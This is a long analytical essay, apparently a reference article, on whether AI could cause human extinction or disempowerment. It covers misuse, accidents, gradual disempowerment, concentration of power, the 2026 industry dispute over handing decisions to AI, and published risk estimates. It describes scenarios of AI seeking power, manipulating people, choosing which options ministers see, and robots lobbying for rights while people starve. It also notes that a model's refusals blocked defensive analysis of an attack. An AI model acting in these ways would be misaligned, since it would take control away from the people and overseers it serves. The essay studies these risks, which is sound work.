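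None of this makes it likely that a war would kill everyone. RAND's extinction study found that some people would probably survive even if AI launched every nuclear warhead. The drones in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario might keep fighting after their commanders were dead, but their orders are to defend territory. People on a remote island, or in a country with no part in the war, would not cross any red line. For the war to kill them too, the fighting would have to reach them for some other reason, and the drones would have to keep getting fuel and spare parts.

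### Misuse

Very few people have had both the skill and the wish to attempt mass killing. Suppose 10,000 people in the world have the skill, and one person in a million has the wish. If the two are unrelated, we should expect 0.01 people to have both, so probably nobody does. If AI gave 100 million people the same skill, we should expect about 100 people to have both.

The numbers are invented, and the real increase would probably be smaller. Besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practice, which are also hard to get. Learning a dangerous skill the usual way also takes years of work with colleagues who may notice something wrong. But AI could remove some of that protection if it gave a person working alone the help that used to require a team.

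Critch and Tsimerman imagine attackers using AI to practise. In their scenario, companies sell realistic simulations of the world, and some users compete to commit the worst atrocities in them. A few groups come to want human extinction in earnest. Their motives include revenge for past genocides or environmental damage, ending suffering, replacing a species they consider flawed with AI, and enjoying the feeling of power. They rehearse until their plan works in the simulation, then carry it out. To be accurate enough for this, the simulation would have to predict how billions of people and their governments would respond, which would be very hard. Police and health agencies could use the same simulation to find the plan's weaknesses, but they would have to think of the plan first.

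RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology, from 76 countries, and studied 57 of the most advanced in detail. They marked 13 as a high priority for reducing risk and another 15 for case-by-case review. Many of the riskiest were fully open source, so their developers cannot take back copies that people have already made. Scientists use these tools for legitimate research, and a high rating does not mean that a tool would enable someone to cause a pandemic.

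A perfectly obedient AI system would not prevent misuse. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended". If a system always does what its user wants, it will help a murderer as effectively as it helps a doctor. More reliable systems could even increase the danger, because an incompetent attacker would make fewer mistakes.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, putting the developer's wishes ahead of the user's. This helps only if the developer is trustworthy and keeps control of the model. A government that wanted a weapon could train its own model without refusals, and anyone can modify a model whose weights are available to download.

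Refusals can also hinder defence. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on its own computers instead. The agents that had attacked it were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to copy such groups of agents and use them deliberately.

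If an attacker tried to kill everyone, the first attack might kill the attacker's own helpers and destroy the power supply, laboratories and transport needed for a second. Isolated survivors would also be alert by then. Unless AI systems could carry on without people, misuse would be much more likely to cause a terrible disaster with survivors than human extinction.

### Could extinction be an accident?

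Vermeer writes in Scientific American, "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident." Every scenario began with an AI system trying to kill everyone, so the result is little evidence about scenarios the team did not set out to find.

His reason applies more widely, though. Even after society had started to collapse, someone or something would have to keep acting to kill the last survivors, and in an accident there is normally nobody to do this. A faulty system might cut off electricity, poison a water supply or start a war, but the harm usually fades as the system breaks down, runs out of fuel or loses its connections.

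The persistence of a cause can therefore matter more than the number of people it kills at first. Suppose a disaster kills 99% of eight billion people and then ends. If the remaining 80 million grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 460 years. If a lasting condition instead reduced the original population by 5% a year and the decline never stopped, the last person would die after about 445 years. But people would have centuries to find a remedy, so the cause would also have to be one they could not fix.

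The industrial gases in RAND's study would last long enough and would keep warming the planet without further action, but it would be difficult to release enough of them by mistake. RAND's scenario requires a few hundred million tonnes. Industry has unintentionally caused harm with persistent gases before, when chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damaged the ozone layer. But at their peak in the 1980s, factories made only about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. At that rate, reaching RAND's total would take centuries, and governments restricted CFCs within about 15 years of the first scientific warnings. An accident on the necessary scale would require a vastly larger industry and people who either failed to notice the release or could no longer stop it.

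In a separate study of pandemic defence, RAND considers a "saturating" pathogen that multiplies in the environment and threatens people, animals and plants. Survivors could not wait for such a disease to run out of people to infect. RAND recommends research into shelters where people could live for a long time. An accidental release would be enough to start such a disaster, without further human action. RAND presents this as a catastrophe to prepare for, but does not conclude that it would reach everyone.

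Vermeer also allows for a different kind of accident, in which somebody unintentionally creates an AI system with everything it needs to cause extinction, including the objective. Because the system would then kill deliberately, people may agree on everything that happens in this scenario but differ on whether to call it an accident or an attack.

The best counterexample to Vermeer's claim is Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy, in which people starve as solar panels and other infrastructure replace farmland. No follow-up attack is needed, because the activity that kills people is profitable and keeps going. Pollution that is harmless to machines makes things worse. Even this example is not purely accidental, since the machines kill violent protesters "as pests". Under Critch and Tsimerman's own rule of transferred intent, these killings arguably make the extinction intentional, at least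 if the protesters would otherwise have saved the farms.

But most of the deaths in the story come from hunger, and nobody wants them. The story is coherent, so extinction without a plan to kill everyone is at least conceivable. It also assumes a lot. Machines must be able to run the whole economy without people, courts must give them rights, and voters must let them take over politics. Above all, people must lose the power to protect their food supply before they realise they need to.

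## Marginalisation without a takeover

People could lose control of their farmland and much else without any machine seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through a long series of reasonable decisions to let AI do what people used to do. They think the loss could become permanent even if AI improved slowly and no system ever sought power.

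Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and they think this need may do more than deliberate choices to keep the systems serving people. The need is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever existed without it. Even the cruellest governments have needed people to run them, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI that could replace people in nearly every role would end this dependence on them.

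Paul Christiano described a forerunner of this scenario in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. In its first part, AI makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than safety. At first both improve, but a system that is good enough at reducing reports will eventually do so by discouraging complaints instead of preventing crimes. As manipulation gets more sophisticated, people become less able to notice and correct such problems, and humanity goes out "with a whimper". Christiano was mainly concerned with what AI systems would be told to pursue. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why institutions would stop responding to people's objections.

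### Work and income

In a rich country, a customer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and the customer has earned some too. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore do much of the economy's work and, through their spending, decide much of what it produces.

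Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers could move to the tasks that remained. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still had to know which sums were worth doing. If AI can do the remaining tasks as well, workers may have no other work to move to. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI, because a firm whose managers check every decision could lose to a firm that lets AI decide. A company can also copy software in minutes but needs years to train an employee, and labour laws and payroll taxes apply only to the employee. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning skills they expect AI to acquire, which would make them easier to replace.

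An example shows what could happen to incomes. Suppose 100 people live in an economy that produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages. The economy then grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 950 |

Total wages fall by a sixth even though the economy is ten times as rich. If it grew more than twelvefold, total wages would rise, but workers would still earn only a twentieth of all income.

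Everything else depends on who owns the capital and who can tax it. If all 100 people own equal shares, each receives 10 units, ten times as much as before. If one person owns all the capital, the other 99 get half a unit each, slightly less than the 0.6 they used to earn, while the owner gets about 1,900 times as much as any of them. A government could replace the lost wages with a tax of about 1% on income from capital. Sharing the revenue from a 10% tax equally would give the 99 more than twice their old income. Such an economy would produce more than enough for everyone, so mass poverty in it would be a political failure.

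Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People stay well off through dividends or government payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. Most economic activity might eventually consist of building computers to perform calculations that no person understands or cares about. In absolute disempowerment, people can't even meet their basic needs.

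### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. A good recipe spreads because it benefits the people who cook it, and a sect that ruins its members tends to die out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence on people has limited the damage from harmful ideas, though many still survive. If AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading after it had destroyed the community that believed in it.

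They give a small example of culture that machines help to spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but nobody had decided to spread it.

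People also have good reasons to choose AI companionship. A chatbot can offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get elsewhere, and a growing number of users describe one as a close friend. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could also find and exploit psychological weaknesses much faster than society learns to resist. People took decades to recognise the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media.

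People could lose influence over human culture even if it did not decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

Taken alone, the argument about culture is weaker than the one about the economy. As long as people are the paying audience, producers have to hold their attention, and AI audiences would matter much less if they had no money. Work that holds people's attention doesn't necessarily do them good, but this problem existed before AI.

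### The state

Rulers have needed their subjects' labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on historians and political scientists, argue that this is partly why states built schools and extended political rights. Even in dictatorships, the need for educated workers helped bring about democracy, as in South Korea and Taiwan.

Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can be less responsive to them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI could put many more governments in this position. If the government in the example took 30% of all income, wages would supply 60% of its revenue before the change and only 5% afterwards. Oil revenue doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and its army.

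Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, makes a similar argument in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay giving his own views. He writes that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people, including those who carry out orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but autonomous weapons might not, and AI surveillance might identify the organisers before a crowd gathers.

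All of this could happen while elections continue. Politicians might ask AI what law to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means. The RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, describes three ways people could lose their part in decisions. Institutions may automate them out of the process, or AI systems may effectively join the group that decides. In the subtlest, which he calls agenda control, people still make the final choice, but AI has selected the options. For example, a minister might choose among three proposals without knowing that the AI had left out a fourth.

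### Why one safeguard might not rescue another

These systems might keep one another in check, since governments can regulate companies, voters can replace governments, and public opinion can influence both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread the damage. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same with far more money, and could use the favourable laws they won to become even richer.

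Even a successful remedy could create a new weakness. Suppose the government in the example introduces the 10% tax and pays each citizen an equal share. The 99 people without capital now receive about two-thirds of their income from the state. They are richer, but the state could threaten to stop their payments, and they no longer have much work or tax to withhold in response. Protecting people from manipulative AI content has a similar drawback if it gives the government more control over what they read. Giving citizens more direct power over the government would help with that, but it would also make policy more sensitive to whatever shapes their opinions.

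People could guard against these dangers. A constitution could guarantee the payments, for example, or the state could give people shares in the companies so that they received dividends by right. Such protections would work best if people introduced them while the state still needed their consent.

### Whether marginalisation could kill people

Kulveit and colleagues think people who lost enough power might be unable to keep themselves alive. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies could stop making goods that only poor people wanted. Suppose it costs 10 units to feed everyone in the example. After the economy has grown, the same food at the same price takes a fifth of all wages and 1% of total income. If machines' demand for land and energy makes food six times as expensive, it costs 60 units, which is more than all wages combined but only 6% of total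 income. People without capital would then go hungry in a world that could easily feed them, unless owners or governments paid. Chin also describes how losing jobs could leave people unable to afford necessities, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from ensuring that people's needs are met.

Critch and Tsimerman take this to its extreme in a story where people starve as solar panels replace crops. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people befriend them. By 2028 or 2029, people widely debate whether robots are sentient, and many robots argue that they are, having been trained or asked to do so. Meanwhile, politicians with AI advisers all but promise to do whatever the advisers recommend, and the economy improves. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon produce and buy most of the world's goods. Most of the remaining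 people die within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

The story depends on several assumptions beyond the loss of human jobs. The most important is that people stop owning the machines. Some countries in the story ban the ownership of sufficiently intelligent robots as a form of slavery, and elsewhere only a tiny fraction of people still earn anything as owners. If people still owned the machines, most of the economy's income would go to them, and they would spend some of it on food. Robots must also become a majority of voters, because a government that answered only to humans could forbid the conversion of farmland.

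For everyone to die, the robots must also want enormous amounts of land everywhere, since some people would survive if a few countries kept their farms. Finally, the robots must be willing to let people starve. That is odd, because in the scenario people befriended them for their patience and kindness, and they joined the workforce with a pledge to give their earnings to charity. Critch and Tsimerman explain that the moral case for saving humanity has little influence because people are outnumbered and powerless. This explains why people can't force the robots to help, but it doesn't explain why the robots don't want to.

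Marginalisation could therefore cause many deaths through neglect under much weaker assumptions than it would need to cause extinction.

### Owners, advisers and voters

The objection about ownership applies well beyond the farmland story. If people own AI systems, they will receive the income even when nobody earns a wage. Ball accepts this for the sake of argument in another personal essay, *The Silent Consensus*, published on OpenAI's website. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money better than people could. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to take their "hands off the wheel". 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by a career advice organisation, describes a board that tries to overrule its AI, causing the share price to collapse. Shareholders like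 these could be very rich, but ownership protects the people who have it much less against losing control than against poverty.

Another reason for optimism is that well-designed AI could warn people that they were losing influence and represent them in negotiations. 80,000 Hours lists this as a reason to think the problem might solve itself, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to act for people. But even if every company knew that replacing workers would weaken human influence, each might still do it because its competitors would. The companies would also have AI systems arguing for them, probably with more computing power. Still, people have solved many problems of this kind with laws and treaties, and good advice from AI could make these easier to write and enforce. Much would depend on whether ordinary people had access to AI as capable as the systems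 working for companies and governments.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out politics. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating harms, describe only feedback that makes matters worse. But societies interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Their beliefs can also change the outcome, as when customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects the path of AI to branch, reverse or end in open conflict. He calls a rupture caused by people expecting very advanced AI a "social singularity", and thinks it could come before the technology does. A violent conflict over AI could also be a disaster.

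Jedlička is right that a society sliding into powerlessness without serious opposition would be very unusual. But the history he relies on comes entirely from periods when governments and employers needed people. A general strike works because it stops work, and if the work carried on without them, the strikers would have to rely on votes, courts and the sympathy of those in charge. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept that people have often changed course and still doubt that they could do so late in the process. Both arguments imply that opposition would be most effective early.

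Narayanan and Kapoor reject an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. If so, companies would still need people, and the main premise of gradual disempowerment would be false. However, they say they do not know what comes after the world they describe. Their forecast also requires human supervision to remain worth paying for. That is likely where mistakes are expensive or the law demands a responsible person, but less likely where supervision mostly causes delay.

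A few people might accept permanent disempowerment if life were pleasant enough, but others would find it intolerable. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions could look like a utopia run by benevolent machines. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Vie McCoy left OpenAI in December over fears that humanity might survive and prosper but never govern itself again. McCoy suggested that people think about "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)".

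### Power in a few hands

Ball's team at OpenAI considers the concentration of power the most serious long-run risk from AI. The mechanism is the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a ruler who doesn't need soldiers, officials or taxpayers has little reason to bargain with them, but in this case a person is still in charge. In the example, the person who owns all the capital could feed the other 99 or let them starve, and the machines would carry out either decision.

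The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. Making AI systems more obedient helps if the danger is that they will stop serving anyone, but it could make things worse if the danger is a dictator, because obedient systems could replace soldiers who would refuse to shoot. A model that refused to help with a coup would be useful against a dictator, but people who fear losing control to machines might worry about a model that decided for itself which orders were legitimate.

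One outcome could also lead to the other. The companies and politicians who adopt AI first would probably gain power, as 80,000 Hours describes, and would have no reason to feel disempowered. They might hand more decisions to AI to stay ahead of one another, until they understood too little about their own organisations to change them. Jedlička notes that a handful of corporations already control the leading AI research, so few people would be in this position at first.

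### Whether the thesis needs misaligned AI

Kulveit and colleagues say that societies could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. A company's AI that cuts the wage bill, or a ministry's AI that predicts protests, may be doing what its developers and users intended. Making each model follow instructions would therefore not be enough to prevent this drift.

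But it is harder to explain how humanity as a whole would lose control if AI systems are obedient. If every system in the example obeys its owner, all 950 units of capital income belong to people, who can decide how to use them. One person might own all of it, which would be a terrible concentration of power, but a human would still have a great deal of influence.

Competition might close this gap by forcing owners to put growth before their own wishes. Suppose two companies both earn 30% a year on their capital. The first spends a tenth of its profits on things its owners want, so it grows by 27%, while the second reinvests everything and grows by 30%. After 50 years, the second is about three times as large as the first, and after a century about ten times. Owners who spent money on people would fall behind, but slowly. A tax or treaty that applied to both companies could remove much of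 the pressure to reinvest everything. That pressure might be much stronger in a war, or in an economy that doubled every few months.

Misaligned AI would make marginalisation far more likely. If AI managers cared slightly more about growth than their owners did, people could lose their influence without anyone being forced. Even with perfectly obedient AI, most people could lose their influence, but it would be surprising if everyone did.

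### Early signs

Labour's share of income is so far weak evidence for or against the marginalisation thesis. Kulveit and colleagues described the US share as remarkably stable in January 2025, so their argument began as a forecast. In their simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If something like this is right, good wages in 2026 would be a poor guide to what happens later. A fall in labour's share would not prove the thesis either, because globalisation, weak unions and monopolies can also lower it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, which would help to distinguish these causes.

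There is much clearer evidence of delegation, at least inside AI companies. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. This shows that a company under competitive pressure will quickly hand over skilled work, but people may still be making the decisions, choosing what to build and rejecting what they dislike. Boudreaux suggests better measures, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. Even these would need careful interpretation, since rare overrides could mean either that the advice was excellent or that people had stopped checking it.

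The evidence on political influence is mixed. Governments seem to want AI that can replace soldiers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company risked its future by refusing, in the face of legal sanctions, to let its existing models be used in autonomous weapons. In that case a company acted as a check on the state, but voters have no say over the company.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that recent polls show substantial public concern about AI and the data centres it needs. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate, has argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots. Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios ignore this kind of resistance. It is still unclear whether the resistance will change much, and none of this evidence measures whether AI has made citizens less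 influential.

### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent systems. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. It cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of the view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should mostly stop driving once statistics show that machines drive more safely.

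Mills also collected some of Amodei's earlier remarks. He told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

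Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning government over to AI a terrible idea. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy, and that people should reject rule by AI for the same reason they reject autocracy, even if the claim were true. He has mixed views on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he distinguished from letting it govern. He thinks it may be right to limit how independently AI builds its successors, and to slow or stop some uses so that workers have time to adapt.

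Amodei's rivals presented themselves as defenders of human agency. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over the future for it. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

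Ball had started using the phrase "silent consensus" for the expectation that machines will replace humans as the main force in society. At Harvard in October, he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He told Mills that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that some of them welcome the outcome.

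The executives who spoke publicly agree, then, on whether AI should govern, and their products do not suggest a deep disagreement about automating tasks. But the gradual disempowerment thesis is about those tasks. AI could end up governing without anyone voting for it if officials let it draft the laws, assess the evidence and choose the options, since each of these looks like a task. Amodei's distinction rules out a deliberate transfer of power but does not establish when a minister should stop delegating. Altman came closer to this problem when he said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, that companies must allow for competitive pressure and for accidental as well as intentional transfers of control.

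In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi thinks Axios was unfair to Anthropic, because people already let AI make some decisions whenever they use a coding agent. He also found Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. He objects that no AI company has a workable alternative to handing over control, and the only one he knows of is not building superintelligence. Zvi discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that people stay in charge and well-behaved systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. Barak himself says this would fail at the present pace of AI progress. It would need a cap on that pace, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

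## How likely the outcomes are judged to be

Every figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe is a judgment. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Some people split the question into parts, estimate the probability of each and multiply them, while others give a single number in answer to a survey.

### Carlsmith's six premises

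In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that represent the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would do for them. He split the argument into premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

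| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
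| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five figures by only about a seventh, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the product to about 10%. A reader who thinks the models of late 2026 already meet the first premise, or soon will, can set its probability to 100%, and Carlsmith's other original figures then give about 8%.

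Carlsmith describes several ways in which this method could mislead. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would be strong evidence that people are bad at controlling them, and a reader who forgets this will set the fifth probability too low. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower answer. Six premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, while twelve give 28%. Carlsmith would also add a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

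He also has doubts in the other direction, because very specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and because most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a more basic objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe seem to require many steps, but making catastrophe extremely unlikely may require many steps too. Suppose someone is 80% confident that each of four independent safeguards will work. If any one of them is enough to save humanity, the probability of catastrophe is 0.16%. If humanity needs all four, it is 59%. The estimate depends far more on how many safeguards are needed than on whether confidence in each is 80% or 70%.

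### Four chances to survive

Cappelen and colleagues take the more hopeful picture, in which any one of four things is enough for humanity to survive: a scientific barrier, a ban on the research, AI with harmless goals, or oversight that catches dangerous systems. They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, one for each. Humanity tosses the next coin only if the last one landed tails, and is doomed only if all four land tails.

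The probability of doom is therefore the product of the four layers' chances of failure, each estimated assuming that the earlier layers have failed. The calculation covers the next few thousand years, and doom includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy.

| Chance that each layer works, if the earlier ones fail | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 65.6% |
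| 10% barrier, 20% ban, 50% goals, 40% oversight | 21.6% |

Disagreements about each layer compound when there are several. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of success thinks its failure is nine times as likely as an optimist does who gives it 90%. With four layers, the pessimist thinks it is 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561, times as likely that all of them fail. Their probabilities of survival are much closer, at 34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist.

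Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk of AI destroying humanity is probably at least 5%, because a much lower figure requires being very confident in at least one of the ways humanity could survive. Someone who sees an 80% chance that a barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, for example, can put the risk below 5% only by also thinking that, if AI did become that powerful, good goals or oversight would save humanity more than 75% of the time.

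This is a useful test of an optimist's consistency, but the 6.25% figure means little. Someone with no idea whether the layers would work might well choose 50% for each, and the result would then depend on how many layers there are. Two layers would give 25%, and six would give 1.6%.

The layers might also fail together. For example, there might be two equally likely kinds of world: an easy one, where each layer has a 90% chance of working, and a hard one, where each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both, each layer works half the time, so treating the four layers as independent gives a 6.25% chance of doom. But the true probability is the average of 0.01% in the easy world and 65.6% in the hard one, which is about 33%. If three layers had already failed, we could be almost certain that we were in the hard world, and the last layer would have about a 10% chance of working.

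There are good reasons to expect these failures to be connected. A race between countries would make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time to work on the systems' goals and on ways to detect bad ones. A system clever enough to hide its goals during training might also hide them from inspectors. The formula allows for such connections, since it uses the chance of each success given the earlier failures, but people may not lower their later estimates enough.

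When one layer works, it can even weaken another. In a story by Cappelen and colleagues, a system able to destroy a small city appears in 2030, and safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

### What surveys have found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, out of about 20,000 contacted in the autumn of 2023. One question asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

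The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is about 17%. Someone who hears only that "AI researchers say 5%" would not guess that many put the risk several times higher, or that others put it at zero.

The 2022 survey had produced almost the same figures. Katja Grace, who leads the series, ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace's *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as coming soon. The best-known figures for AI researchers therefore predate most of the progress of the past three years.

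People who work on AI risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of the present-day kind remained.

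The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

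| Catastrophe happens by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Panellists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

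The table does not give an overall probability, which would also require the chance of each scenario. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored any in between, would get 6% by 2100. The institute's earlier announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but a reader objected that it had misreported the answers to that question.

Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament, in 2022, estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

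Individual estimates vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two estimates of the chance of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it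 at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### Why the figures do not belong on one scale

It is tempting to line these numbers up from the calmest group to the most frightened. But the groups were answering different questions.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
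| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The 2026 experts' 10% and the safety leaders' 25% are estimates of different outcomes. A plague that killed a billion people would fall under the experts' definition, but the leaders' definition would exclude it if the survivors kept control of their future. The leaders' definition does include a peaceful and permanent loss of influence, which the experts' leaves out because nobody would have died. The leaders' figure is therefore not two and a half times as pessimistic as the experts'.

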